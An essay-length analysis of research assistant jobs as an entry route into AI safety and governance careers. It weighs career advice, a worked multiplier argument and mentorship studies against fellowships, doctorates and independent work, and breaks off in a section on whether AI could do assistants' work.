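# Research assistant roles as an entry point into AI safety and governance

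## The research assistant's job and the advice to start there

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use the technology. Both fields are young, and both attract more newcomers than their experienced researchers have time to train. Newcomers are often advised to start as a research assistant, someone paid to do parts of a senior researcher's projects, such as literature reviews, data work, coding, drafting and checking. The senior researcher, called the principal investigator in a university lab, decides what the project is.

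Most of the advice comes from people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They shared it in essays, career guides and replies to strangers' questions, so the written record is thin and much of it consists of individuals describing their own experience.

### What an assistant does

In the simplest form of the job, one assistant helps one senior researcher write a paper or a book. The assistant finds and summarises what others have written on a point, checks arguments and proofs for holes, turns notes into a draft and tracks down references. The nearest documented case in AI safety is Ryan Carey's year under Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, which Ryan Carey and Tegan McCaslin (2019) describe in an essay on stalled careers. The post ended when the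 project wound down, which is typical of a job that depends on one person's plans. Carey and McCaslin also point out that anyone who offers to assist is asking to be managed, which makes work for the senior researcher.

Policy institutes and think tanks divide the work among more people. According to *Think tank research*, an older guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, junior staff collect and analyse data, read academic papers, government documents and news stories, and contribute to reports. Project directors set the direction of the research, decide which conclusions the think tank will adopt, and present them to journalists and officials. The guide draws on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, so its account is rough. Research assistants are among the junior staff, and in Washington they often do a fair amount of clerical work too, such as handling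 a senior fellow's travel, an event or a budget. Some think tanks have assistants ghostwrite for senior scholars, so the assistants get no byline for that work.

Other policy bodies want someone closer to a junior scientist. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI risk research body, advertised for a *Research Assistant* (closing date 1 June 2026) to join a team that studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour. The assistant designs and runs studies with the team's research scientists, including randomised controlled trials. Applicants need strong Python or R, advanced statistical modelling and experience of running experiments on people. The contract lasts six months, the pay is £65,000 to £75,000, and the assistant may have chances to co-author or even lead papers. The institute had recent master's graduates and early doctoral students in mind, and a complete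 beginner would struggle to get the post.

The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), an April advertisement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offered one job at two grades, paying £31,236 to £35,608 for a research assistant and £37,694 to £46,049 for a research associate. The work is on a programme to help the public and civil servants access research. Here "research assistant" is a pay grade, and the title is little guide to whether the holder will work closely with anyone in particular.

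In a university machine-learning lab, the assistant mostly writes and runs code: preparing datasets, implementing a method and the older methods it is compared with, training and testing models, and reproducing earlier results to check that the code is correct. The assistant may well report day to day to a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher. The assistant gets a reference and a place in the list of authors, both of which matter for the next step. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, its guide to the technical side of the field, estimates that an applicant to a top-20 machine-learning doctorate probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. An assistant who ran the experiments might hope for about third-author credit.

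### Neighbouring posts

Several other junior posts involve much the same daily work. They differ in who chooses the question, whose name goes on the result, and how long the post lasts. The table shows the usual pattern, but every row has exceptions.

| Post | Who chooses the question | Whose name goes on the work | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | The senior researcher | The senior researcher's; the assistant may be a co-author, get a line of thanks, or go unmentioned | Six months to two years |
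| Research analyst | The employer, who hands the analyst whole assignments | The analyst's or the employer's | Open-ended |
| Fellow | The fellow, with a mentor's advice | The fellow's | Often a few months |
| Research engineer | A research lead | The team's | Open-ended |
| Doctoral student | The student, within the supervisor's field | The student's, usually first | Four to six years |

The title "research analyst" causes the most confusion, because Open Philanthropy, for years one of the field's largest funders, also shortened it to "RA". An analyst there investigated a question and wrote up the answer, whereas a research assistant works on part of somebody else's question. Readers of old forum threads about "RA jobs" have to check which role the writer meant.

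"Fellow" is nearly as ambiguous. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit with an office in London, uses the word for two different roles. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes a three-month programme in which newcomers spend two weeks working out what project would be most valuable and ten weeks doing it. A supervisor comments on the work but does not own it. *Research Fellow* advertises a job for experienced researchers on two-year contracts, who help set the research agenda and supervise juniors. GovAI also has one-year Research Scholar positions for people with less experience. When advisers tell a beginner to "get a fellowship", they mean the short programme.

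80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the research out. Research assistants and most engineers are both contributors, but engineers need to have the skill before they start. The safety team at Google DeepMind suggested a rough test for its own engineering posts, which was whether the applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Engineers can also stay in that role for a whole career, whereas few people plan to remain research assistants.

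A doctorate differs from an assistant role mainly in who chooses the research question. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and an assistant gets little practice in setting one. People often spend a year or two as an assistant before starting a doctorate. Economists call this a "pre-doc", and pre-docs have spread to other fields.

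### Where the advice comes from

The earliest of the AI policy guides, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, does not mention research assistant posts. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote it for 80,000 Hours in 2017. He urged newcomers to learn as much as they could, meet people in the field, and take internships and government fellowships. In an appendix, the funder Nick Beckstead suggested that a self-directed person spend 50 to 500 hours on an open question to see whether they could make progress alone. Brundage also told readers to express interest in places that had no position listed, a tactic later advisers would recommend for finding research assistant work.

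Two years later, Carey and McCaslin made the case explicitly in an essay for people who have been turned down for several jobs in effective altruism's priority areas. They suggested four strategies: "Get Skilled", "Get Humble", "Get Outside" and "Get Weird". Getting humble means helping someone more senior. For a researcher, they wrote, this "probably means being a research assistant"; for others it could mean helping to run events or working as a productive person's personal assistant. They thought people undervalued such jobs, partly because of the multiplier argument that raising a very productive person's output can do more good than working alone.

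Carey and McCaslin claimed that assisting a senior researcher was an underused path and would be excellent for those who could get onto it, but they did not say that everyone should start there. They called their first strategy, getting trained somewhere outside the movement, probably the safest and most accessible for most people. They also warned that few senior people will take on an assistant. Some lack the time to manage one, some cannot pay, and many will want a good deal of evidence that the newcomer can add value.

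Markus Anderljung of GovAI gave the plainest version of the advice in the early 2020s, when an undergraduate asked in an online discussion whether GovAI had anything for people at the very start of their careers. He first suggested trying to become a research assistant to someone whose work the student found interesting, and added that such posts often go unadvertised. He also suggested trying to answer a research question independently and applying to the summer research programmes that student groups were then running. GovAI had used undergraduates as assistants in the past, he wrote, but he expected it to do better with people who already had some relevant background, so it did not expect to supply many of these posts.

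Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that "alignment is mentorship-constrained", which is probably the most quoted premise for starting as a research assistant. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Because of this shortage of mentors, he advised people with little research experience to prioritize finding the best possible mentor. His examples were research in a professor's lab and internships at AI companies, and he thought the best mentor might well be someone outside alignment. A research assistant job fits this advice, but so do a doctorate and a good fellowship. For governance research, he instead advised picking one neglected topic, writing about it, and trying to become the expert on it. He thought a beginner might advance knowledge within six months.

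### What 80,000 Hours has recommended

80,000 Hours is the best-known source of career advice in this area, but its guides don't show that the advice to start as a research assistant began there. The older guides mention assistant posts, but for narrower purposes.

In its think tank guide, 80,000 Hours lists research assistant work alongside internships as something that can help a recent graduate "stand out from the pack" when applying for think tank jobs. Its technical guide presents the role mainly as a step towards a doctorate. A pre-doctoral assistant post can be good career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that improve later options) if the research is relevant, and someone who lacks publications and references may need "a year or two" in one before a doctoral programme will take them. 80,000 Hours warns that these posts can be quite competitive. It also lists assisting, along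 with internships and doctorates, among the ways to get experience for theoretical work. This advice favours research assistant roles, but it doesn't go as far as telling newcomers to AI safety to start by assisting a leading figure.

There is even less advice about assistant posts in policy. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an older outline of that career path, blames "a lack of mentors and positions" for how hard the field is to enter. The first steps it suggests include think tank internships and working as a researcher or staffer for a politician. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) ranks routes such as AI company jobs, government fellowships, postgraduate study, think tanks and congressional staff work, but its main text doesn't mention assistant posts. The closest it comes is a tip 80,000 Hours regularly heard from people with government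 experience, which is to find an official who is rising fast, become that person's mentee and make yourself indispensable. The logic is much like Carey and McCaslin's, with an official in place of the researcher.

As of July 2026, 80,000 Hours' current guide, *AI policy and strategy research*, does not mention assistants. It advises beginners to get research experience "in academia, via a fellowship, or on your own". Students should choose research-heavy courses, and others can write up analyses, put them on a blog and ask people they respect for comments. If a month or so of this brings no encouragement and little progress, the guide advises against putting much more time into solo research, since many researchers need mentors and colleagues, and suggests a fellowship or a graduate programme. At that point, Carey and McCaslin would have suggested assisting someone. An assistant's job would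 still count as research experience, which 80,000 Hours calls the single most important qualification, because the guide includes full-time research jobs.

### The usual institutions today

The places that older advice tends to name have changed a good deal. Carey and McCaslin named FHI, where Carey then worked, and MIRI as places that heard too rarely from would-be assistants. But the Oxford faculty that housed FHI froze its hiring in 2020, so FHI was already closed to anyone who read the essay more than a year or so after it came out. FHI shut down in April 2024.

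Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and older guides use the former name. Its junior posts were research analyst jobs, so a search for "research assistant" may miss them. It is still the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this when it lists the organisation among places doing strong AI policy research.

GovAI began inside FHI and became independent in 2021, so it continued after FHI closed. In an advertisement for a research manager, open until 27 September 2026, GovAI said it was growing quickly and had the funding to continue. It runs two fellowships a year in London, each for about 40 to 50 people. The entry routes it now advertises to less experienced researchers are these fellowships and the one-year scholar posts. In both, newcomers work mainly on their own projects.

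The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its researchers began working on AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and later testified to Congress on hardware controls. 80,000 Hours puts CSET first in its list of think tanks.

The technical guide lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, as an example of where to do an internship in AI safety. 80,000 Hours cautions that interns in AI safety may find it harder to publish and get less mentorship than they would in an ordinary machine-learning group.

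## The case for assisting an established researcher

Advocates of assistant jobs make two arguments. The multiplier argument is that an assistant can do good through someone else's work. The learning argument is that an assistant should pick up research skills faster beside someone who already has them. A job can be good on one count and poor on the other. Handling a busy researcher's email and travel may free a lot of valuable time but teach little about research. A year on a project that fails can still be an excellent education.

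### The multiplier argument

Matthew van der Merwe has made the multiplier argument most explicitly, in an online comment about his own choice. After two years in finance, he planned to join the first cohort of FHI's Research Scholars Programme and spend two years on independent projects. Instead he became research assistant and project manager to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who was writing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He worked for Ord from 2018 to 2020, then became research assistant to Nick Bostrom, FHI's director.

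Before taking the job, he reasoned that if he could raise the book's impact by about 10% in two years of assisting Ord, his own projects would have to achieve at least a tenth of the book's impact in the same time to be the better choice. He thought that finding and finishing a project that good would take him much longer.

A newcomer can use this argument without knowing X. They only have to judge whether two years of their own work would achieve a tenth of what the senior researcher's project will. For a book that van der Merwe regarded as the canonical one on existential risk, the answer seemed clearly to be no. For an ordinary academic monograph, it might well be yes. The argument depends on a few people producing a very large share of what matters in a field, and Carey and McCaslin think newcomers underestimate how large that share is. It also depends on the newcomer picking one of those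 few people, since contributing 10% to a project has no value if the project achieves nothing.

Van der Merwe thought an assistant could help a senior researcher make better decisions, from whether to appear on a podcast to whether to write a book, and help carry them out. Ord had already decided to write the book, so van der Merwe mostly helped him carry out that decision. He worked on improving the text, keeping to the publication schedule and promoting the book, and he took over some of Ord's work. He later estimated, very roughly, that he had added 5–25% to the book's impact and freed 10–33% of Ord's time.

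Over two years, the time freed comes to between two and a half and eight months. If that had been the only benefit, Ord's time would have had to be worth three to ten times his assistant's for the exchange to break even. Advocates would readily believe that of a leading researcher. But van der Merwe was estimating his own usefulness, and nobody can observe how the book would have fared without him. A weak assistant can also take up more of a supervisor's time than they save, as a research assistant in economics warned in another online discussion.

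The calculation leaves out what Ord would have done if van der Merwe had turned the job down. Ord might have hired someone else, who would also have improved the book. The table subtracts the replacement's contribution, using invented numbers for the replacement and van der Merwe's original guess of 10% for himself.

| What the next-best assistant would have added | Difference van der Merwe made to the book |
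|---|---|
| Nothing, because Ord would have hired nobody | 0.10X |
| 5% | 0.05X |
| 8% | 0.02X |
| 10% | 0 |

In the third row, van der Merwe's independent projects would have needed to achieve only 0.02X to beat assisting Ord, a fifth of the original target. His later estimates shrink in the same way if the next-best assistant would have been 80% as useful as he was. His range of 5–25% falls to 1–5%, and the share of Ord's time that he personally freed falls to about 2–7%.

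A full accounting would add some of this back, because the person who didn't get the job does something else, and whatever that achieves counts in van der Merwe's favour. Replacement also affects the alternative, because somebody else may take the unused place on the scholars programme or get to the same independent project a year later.

How much to subtract depends mostly on how the job came about. Carey and McCaslin thought that too few people offered to assist. If a senior researcher would otherwise have had no assistant, the first row of the table is about right. A well-advertised job with dozens of strong applicants is likely to be nearer the bottom row, because the first and second choices are probably about equally good.

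### The learning argument

Van der Merwe took the job for its impact and was surprised by how much he learned. He had fewer chances to choose projects and publish papers than he would have had alone, but he thought the benefits of working closely with a top researcher substantially outweighed that. Overall, he thought the job had sped up his development by a few years compared with independent research.

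Another assistant offered a possible explanation. Michael Aird published notes from a call with this person, whom he did not name, while writing a series of posts on improving effective altruism's research pipeline. The assistant described producing "intermediate products", mostly literature reviews, which the senior researcher then used in his own work. A mistake in a review could end up in the senior researcher's argument, so he had a strong reason to read it closely and point out problems promptly. The assistant thought that if he had been working on a separate project, the senior researcher would only have looked it over and graded it.

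This differs from a fellowship such as GovAI's, where the supervisor comments on a project that belongs to the fellow. A conscientious supervisor may still give excellent comments, but their own work does not suffer if they skim. But the assistant has this advantage only if he sees the corrections. A senior researcher in a hurry can fix a poor draft without showing him the changes, in which case he learns nothing from them.

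Aird's interviewee also valued the breadth of the reading. The job gave him more reason than almost anyone to learn about everything within the senior researcher's broad topic, and he thought a doctorate would neither have allowed nor encouraged that. He said he had definitely learned more than he would have in a doctorate, though he could only guess at what a doctorate would have taught him.

Aird said both assistants he had heard from were very positive, and wondered how much weight to give that. The interviewee thought it deserved some, because he likes having his name on things and would not have predicted that the role would suit him. Still, two people are very few, and both worked for supervisors they admired. The economics assistant replied that such accounts reasonably describe working for a good supervisor, but that there are many bad supervisors.

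Ryan Carey says he learned a huge amount about writing papers, having good research intuitions and the relevant mathematics during a year working under Jessica Taylor at MIRI. He says he improved much faster there than when he was studying in a machine-learning lab, and much faster in the lab than when he was taking classes or teaching himself. This is one person's memory of different stages of his training, and people may learn faster once they have the basics. Taylor was about as young as Carey, had the same level of credentials and lacked management experience, so he probably learned more from working closely with Taylor on a shared problem than from Taylor's seniority.

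Carey's "research intuitions" overlap with what many researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Textbooks teach it badly because most of the evidence for it is never published. A paper shows the question its author chose, but not the ones they dropped or why. An assistant can watch a senior researcher make these choices. They might spend a week on a promising line of argument, see the researcher abandon it after ten minutes, and ask why. After enough of these episodes, the assistant may start to predict the researcher's judgments.

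Sociologists of science call this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people mostly pass it on in person. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, count selecting problems, framing questions, answering reviewers and presenting results well as tacit knowledge. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi adds that, as far as anyone knows, people pass on tacit knowledge most fully face to face. If he is right, a remote assistant who exchanges documents with a senior researcher would miss part of the benefit. Even an assistant who works in person mostly watches someone else choose projects, and Aird's interviewee regretted getting no practice at choosing them himself.

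### Studies of mentors and protégés

The closest systematic evidence comes from studies of scientists and their mentors, usually doctoral supervisors. The findings apply only loosely to research assistants, who do part of someone else's project for a year or two, whereas a supervisor typically guides a student's thesis for several years. The findings also share a selection problem, because able students seek out able mentors, who then choose among them. The students of leading scientists would probably do better than average even if their mentors taught them nothing.

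Mentoring in general appears to have modest effects. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a paper on mentoring for female undergraduates, cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which students with mentors did slightly better academically than those without. The average correlation was 0.19, which corresponds to under 4% of the variation between students. The advocates are making a narrower claim, about working closely with an unusually good researcher.

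*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing that. Li and colleagues studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and identified those who had published with a top scientist (someone in the most-cited 5% of the discipline) within three years of their first paper. Among junior researchers who did not stand out in publications, citations or the prestige of their institution, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor were top scientists themselves in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without.

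To reduce selection bias, Li and colleagues then formed 4,875 pairs of juniors with similar early records, only one of whom had a top coauthor. The junior with the top coauthor went on to receive 15–38% more citations on average, depending on the field, even excluding papers from the first three years. In a regression with similar controls, having an early top coauthor raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by 14–19%. For someone who started with a 25% chance, that would raise it to about 27% or 28%, a much smaller difference than in the raw comparison.

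Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out top scientists attracting the best students, though they think the collaboration is the more likely cause. Their sample also includes only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so it cannot show whether a top coauthor helps anyone stay in research. The advantage went to coauthors, and part of it came through repeated access to other top scientists. An assistant who is only thanked in the acknowledgements would count as having no top coauthor.

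Ma and colleagues tried a cleverer way to control for selection, using records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won a first scientific prize. They then compared the students who had graduated before that prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that mentors with similar records should have attracted equally good students, so any later gap between those students would reflect something the future prizewinner had passed on.

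Protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves, or 2.1 times as likely after adjustment for other differences. For election to the US National Academy of Sciences, adjustment reduced the figure from 4.4 to 1.4. Kellogg Insight reported that these students were "almost six times more likely" to become superstars, meaning people with a prize, Academy membership and citations in the top quarter of their field. After adjustment, they were 1.5 times as likely.

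The two groups of students looked similar at the start. Their first jobs were at similarly ranked universities, and a sample of IQ scores showed no difference. For about ten years the students of the other mentors had better records, averaging 37 citations a year against 28, before the future prizewinners' students overtook them. That is hard to explain if the future prizewinners just got stronger students. But students choose supervisors partly on conversation and gossip, and ambitious students may notice who is doing exciting work years before a prize committee does. Matching on publication records cannot remove this selection effect.

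The stage of a mentor's career may matter more than their fame. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured how many students each went on to train, a number that tends to rise with publications and was much higher among members of the National Academy. They calculated the expected numbers by randomly rewiring the mathematicians' academic family tree. Protégés of mentors who trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, their early students trained 29% more than expected, but students from the last third of their careers trained 31% fewer.

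Prolific mentors may give each student less attention as the years pass. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who hope to train many others may seek out such mentors early, in which case attention would matter little. Either way, the result gives a newcomer some reason to consider a rising researcher with time to spare as well as a celebrated one. Carey's year with Taylor fits that pattern.

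Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, found that postdoctoral mentors had a statistically more important role in academic success than graduate supervisors did. They found no sign that this merely reflected trainees moving to more prestigious mentors. Most assistants in AI safety, however, meet their senior researcher before either stage. The evidence for them is also mixed in *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?*, a study at one university. The supervision team's research experience predicted how doctoral students fared, but the students' own earlier research training did not. The university admitted only people who had already completed a research project with a good grade, though, so everyone in the comparison had some training.

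Newer work continues to find that successful mentors tend to have successful protégés. *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* (2023) ranks mentors and protégés by citations and shows that the correlation between their ranks has risen across successive cohorts. This could be because mentors have become more influential, or because the best students have become more likely to work with the best-known supervisors.

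### Staying close for too long

Several of these studies also suggest that protégés do best when they eventually move away from their mentor's topics. In Ma and colleagues' data, the most successful protégés worked on different topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined over 500,000 mentor–protégé pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics and found that protégés' impact peaked at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics. High-impact scientists often began in one of their mentor's secondary areas and then moved to their own topics. Impact was lower among protégés who wrote many papers with their mentor and higher among those who worked with the mentor's other collaborators.

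This may partly be arithmetic, because a successful scientist writes more papers with more people over a lifetime, so the share written with an early mentor falls whether or not independence caused the success. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by measuring the share only during training and the three years after it, to include late papers from the doctorate. Among 239,931 mentor-student pairs in the biosciences, students who published in highly cited journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor, by nearly half a standard deviation.

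Afterwards the association turned slightly negative. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a 0.1-point lower chance of publishing in such journals over the next five years and, among those who did publish there, about 4% fewer papers a year. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that close collaboration caused the later dip. The dip is small, which suggests that a year or two of working on a senior researcher's topics does little lasting damage. The larger penalties in the other studies apply to scientists who kept writing with their mentors for much longer.

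### Economics pre-docs

Economics ought to provide better evidence, because the assistant job is a standard stage of training there. The Econ RA Guide, which nearly 40 current and former assistants helped to write in 2020, calls the posts "essentially apprenticeships". It cites a review of CVs by Schlauch and Startz, who found that 39% of people finishing doctorates at the 50 top-ranked American programmes in 2017 had worked as research assistants after their first degree. The route is therefore common among people who got in, but the figure doesn't measure how many assistants applied and failed, or how the successful ones would have done without the job.

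One analysis of applicants to economics doctorates found no statistical evidence that working as a full-time pre-doc improved the median or best rank of the programmes that accepted an applicant, or the chance of getting into a top-10 or top-30 programme. This weakens the case for taking such a job mainly for the credential. But selection may be hiding a benefit. If people with weaker applications are more likely to take a pre-doc, as 80,000 Hours advises those without publications or references to do, the job could help them a good deal and still leave them level with applicants who never needed it. Admission also measures only a small part of what an assistant might learn.

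Evidence from economics also offers little support for seeking out a famous researcher. *Mentor prestige, job market signals, and career outcomes in economics* (Murray, Stock and Hussey, 2025) followed a cohort of students from several doctoral programmes and found that the prestige of their advisers and dissertation committees had little direct value for predicting their careers. These students were already inside the profession and had other ways to show their ability.

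### What former assistants did next

Van der Merwe listed nine other people who had been research or personal assistants to Ord, Bostrom or the philosopher William MacAskill. Some of them went on to prominent posts. Tanya Singh began as Bostrom's executive assistant and became FHI's director of strategy and operations. Joe Carlsmith, who had assisted Ord, joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in September 2018, where one of his main projects was estimating how quickly the capabilities of frontier AI systems would improve. Carey, who is not on the list, went from MIRI to an internship at FHI and then a full-time research job there.

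These careers show that an assistant job need not be a dead end, but not that these people succeeded because of it. Van der Merwe called his list incomplete, and people remember colleagues who stayed in the field more easily than those who left. The employers had also picked strong candidates. Carlsmith had a philosophy degree from Yale and a graduate degree from Oxford, and had been a doctoral student at New York University, so Open Philanthropy might well have hired him without the assistant job. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019) introduced four new research analysts there, and only Carlsmith's biography mentions a research assistant post. The other three had come from a mathematics doctorate, an investment bank and a start-up.

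## The case for a fellowship, a doctorate or independent work instead

Most people who take an assistant job hope to lead research later, which starts with deciding what to work on. Assistants rarely make that decision. They may also leave with little to show for their work, and much depends on one supervisor. Critics of the advice to take these jobs recommend routes where newcomers run their own projects from the start.

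### Little practice at choosing questions

Aird's interviewee said he had not got better at facing a blank page because he had never had to do it. A senior researcher who asks for a literature review has already decided that the question matters and that somebody will use the answer.

Beginners often get those decisions wrong. A supervisor on ERA, a summer fellowship in Cambridge, has described newcomers who pick a subject as broad as "open-sourcing", or who spend several months on a long paper and then find that no official or researcher has a use for it. After two years without making either mistake, an assistant could still make both in their first independent job.

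Assisting is also a poor test of whether someone suits research. 80,000 Hours warns that most research is fairly independent, so most research careers are a bad fit for people who need to work very closely with a team. An assistant works closely with others all the time, so doing well in the role is weak evidence of how they would do working independently.

Advocates reply that people choose better research questions once they know a field and have watched someone good choose them. Van der Merwe thought the learning outweighed the loss of that choice. Some assistants do get to choose. For example, one person who recommends university lab jobs to students with no better options had designed and led projects as a research assistant.

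Aird's interviewee also wondered whether some people should ideally stay assistants permanently and leave the choosing to others, though he thought pride would get in the way. The economics assistant doubted that this would help much in universities, where postdoctoral researchers often do that work already, but thought it might help in effective altruist institutes. Neither idea helps someone who wants to lead research but has spent three years as an assistant instead, and this objection gets stronger as the job goes on.

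The obvious remedy is to agree on time for one's own project before starting the job. This may take less time from the employer's work than it seems. The economics assistant said that some weeks involve late nights and others very little work, and that supervisors partly pay to have someone on call. An assistant with a project ready could work on it in the quiet weeks. The best topic would probably be near the edge of the senior researcher's interests, so that the senior researcher could still give useful comments and the assistant would have a research direction of their own to pursue afterwards.

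### Credit and an unfamiliar title

Aird's interviewee had produced no public work with his name on it. He called this a difficulty of ego, but it is also a practical problem, because employers and funders look for a track record of work they can inspect and credit to a particular person. They cannot tell which chapters of *The Precipice* van der Merwe improved, or by how much, without asking Ord. An assistant in that position therefore depends heavily on one person's reference.

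In a small field, that reference may be worth more than a mediocre paper. Van der Merwe also pointed to Richard Kahn, who assisted John Maynard Keynes for many years. Economists usually credit Kahn with the fiscal multiplier, the idea that a pound of public spending can raise national income by more than a pound. But Kahn published that idea in his own 1931 article, so his example is a better argument for publishing as an assistant than for assistant work in general.

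Assistants should therefore ask, before accepting a role, what sort of contribution earns authorship and whether they may publish background work separately. A literature review that a senior researcher uses for two paragraphs of a book could also be a useful public report under the assistant's name. Some employers will refuse, particularly think tanks where assistants ghostwrite.

The job title can also be a handicap. Van der Merwe wrote that effective altruists think quite highly of jobs like his, but that the jobs can "sound a bit baffling" to anyone else, and he thought his career capital was fairly specific to the movement. This mainly affects people who assist a single thinker, since economists and Washington think tanks know what a research assistant is. Someone in a more unusual post can ask for a title that describes the work. Van der Merwe was also Ord's project manager, a title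 most employers would understand.

### Depending on one supervisor

The economics assistant thought that dependence on the supervisor might be the only thing all assistant jobs have in common. Working for a bad supervisor can be "positively nightmarish". It is harder than people expect to spot one in advance, and a brilliant publication record doesn't show how well someone manages. The assistant said there are so many bad supervisors because nobody goes into academia to manage people, universities seldom train researchers to do it, and few researchers give much thought to how well they manage.

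Doctoral students run the same risk for longer. The advocate of university lab jobs adds that the posts are informal enough to make leaving a bad one fairly easy, but an assistant who leaves after four months may lose the reference that was the main reason for taking the job.

Applicants can still reduce the risk by talking to former assistants, including any who left early, whom the senior researcher might not suggest. They can ask what the assistants did in an ordinary week, how long their drafts waited for comments, what credit they got and what they did next. Both sides would learn more from a short paid trial than from an interview. Once hired, an assistant can do some work with a second researcher, who can then also vouch for them.

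### How the other routes compare

The table compares research assistant roles with the alternatives, using the GovAI fellowship as the governance example and MATS as the technical one. MATS is a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors.

| Route | Who picks the question | How feedback comes | What the newcomer can show afterwards | Time |
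|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | The senior researcher | Corrections to work that the senior researcher needs | A reference, and sometimes co-authorship | Six months to two years |
| GovAI fellowship | The fellow, in the first two weeks | Comments from a supervisor | A project of their own | Three months |
| MATS | The mentor, the fellow or both | Regular meetings with the mentor | Often a paper or a public write-up | About three months, with a possible extension |
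| Doctorate | The student, within the supervisor's field | The supervisor, then journal or conference reviewers | A degree, a thesis and usually papers | Four to six years |
| Independent work | The newcomer | Whoever agrees to read it | Whatever they publish | A weekend to six months or more |

A fellowship deals with two of the objections, since fellows usually have a say in the research question and put their names on the result. A poor supervisor also does less damage in three months, and fellows can turn to programme staff. The drawback is the pace, as GovAI's ten weeks of project work leave little time to try a second idea if the first fails. The ERA supervisor suggested spending about two weeks on quick reviews of several topics and the remaining six on the best one. He also told fellows they need not produce a paper, because a short memo or draft legislation may be more useful to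 an official.

A doctorate gives far more time to choose questions, fail and try again, and employers widely recognise it. 80,000 Hours notes that some policy research jobs require an advanced degree. But a doctorate takes years, and the field changes by the month. Ngo warned in 2023 that doctorates are long and that powerful AI might arrive soon, so he told applicants considering a supervisor from outside alignment to make sure that person would be keen to supervise some kind of alignment research.

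Doctoral students don't automatically get the practice that assistants miss, either. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. It found AI-generated writing in none of those filed before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. Within the same programme and year, graduates who had used AI-generated writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. This doesn't show that AI changed anyone's career, since students already heading for industry may care less about writing the thesis themselves. But a student who has a model write the first draft is not learning to write one.

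Advisers disagree most about independent work. Ngo wanted each newcomer to governance research to become the expert on one topic. He listed about two dozen topics that he thought lacked a world expert on how they apply to advanced AI, including how to detect data centres and what powers the American government has to audit technology companies. He told newcomers to favour concrete proposals over analysis and to leave grand strategy until they knew something in detail, and said they could change topics later. His list is more than three years old, so a newcomer should check who has taken up a topic since.

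Aird, who worked on AI governance at the think tank Rethink Priorities, advised nearly the opposite. He told people to put most of their effort into applying for jobs and training programmes and approaching possible mentors. He saw independent research as a quick test of fit, to be done over a few weekend days rather than a few months, or as a fallback for people whose applications had not yet succeeded. He allowed for exceptions but thought most people do better with structure, mentoring and feedback. His team offered both fellowships and assistant posts, so he was recommending the kind of job he helped to provide, but he also knew what applicants lacked.

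Ngo and Aird disagree about how far a beginner can get without a mentor. Ngo's advice is most convincing in areas that have no experts, because nobody could supervise the work closely anyway. For someone who cannot yet tell whether their work is good, Aird's is more convincing. 80,000 Hours' rule of stopping after a month or so without encouragement or progress is a sensible compromise, provided the newcomer has found competent people to read the work, since a lack of response from strangers online is weak evidence that the work is bad.

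### Whether AI can do the assistant's work

The comparison would change if senior researchers stopped needing assistants. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture at Emory University, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. An assistant produces code or a literature review, verifies that it is correct, and judges whether it was what the project needed. Goldsmith-Pinkham argues that AI has already made production much cheaper.

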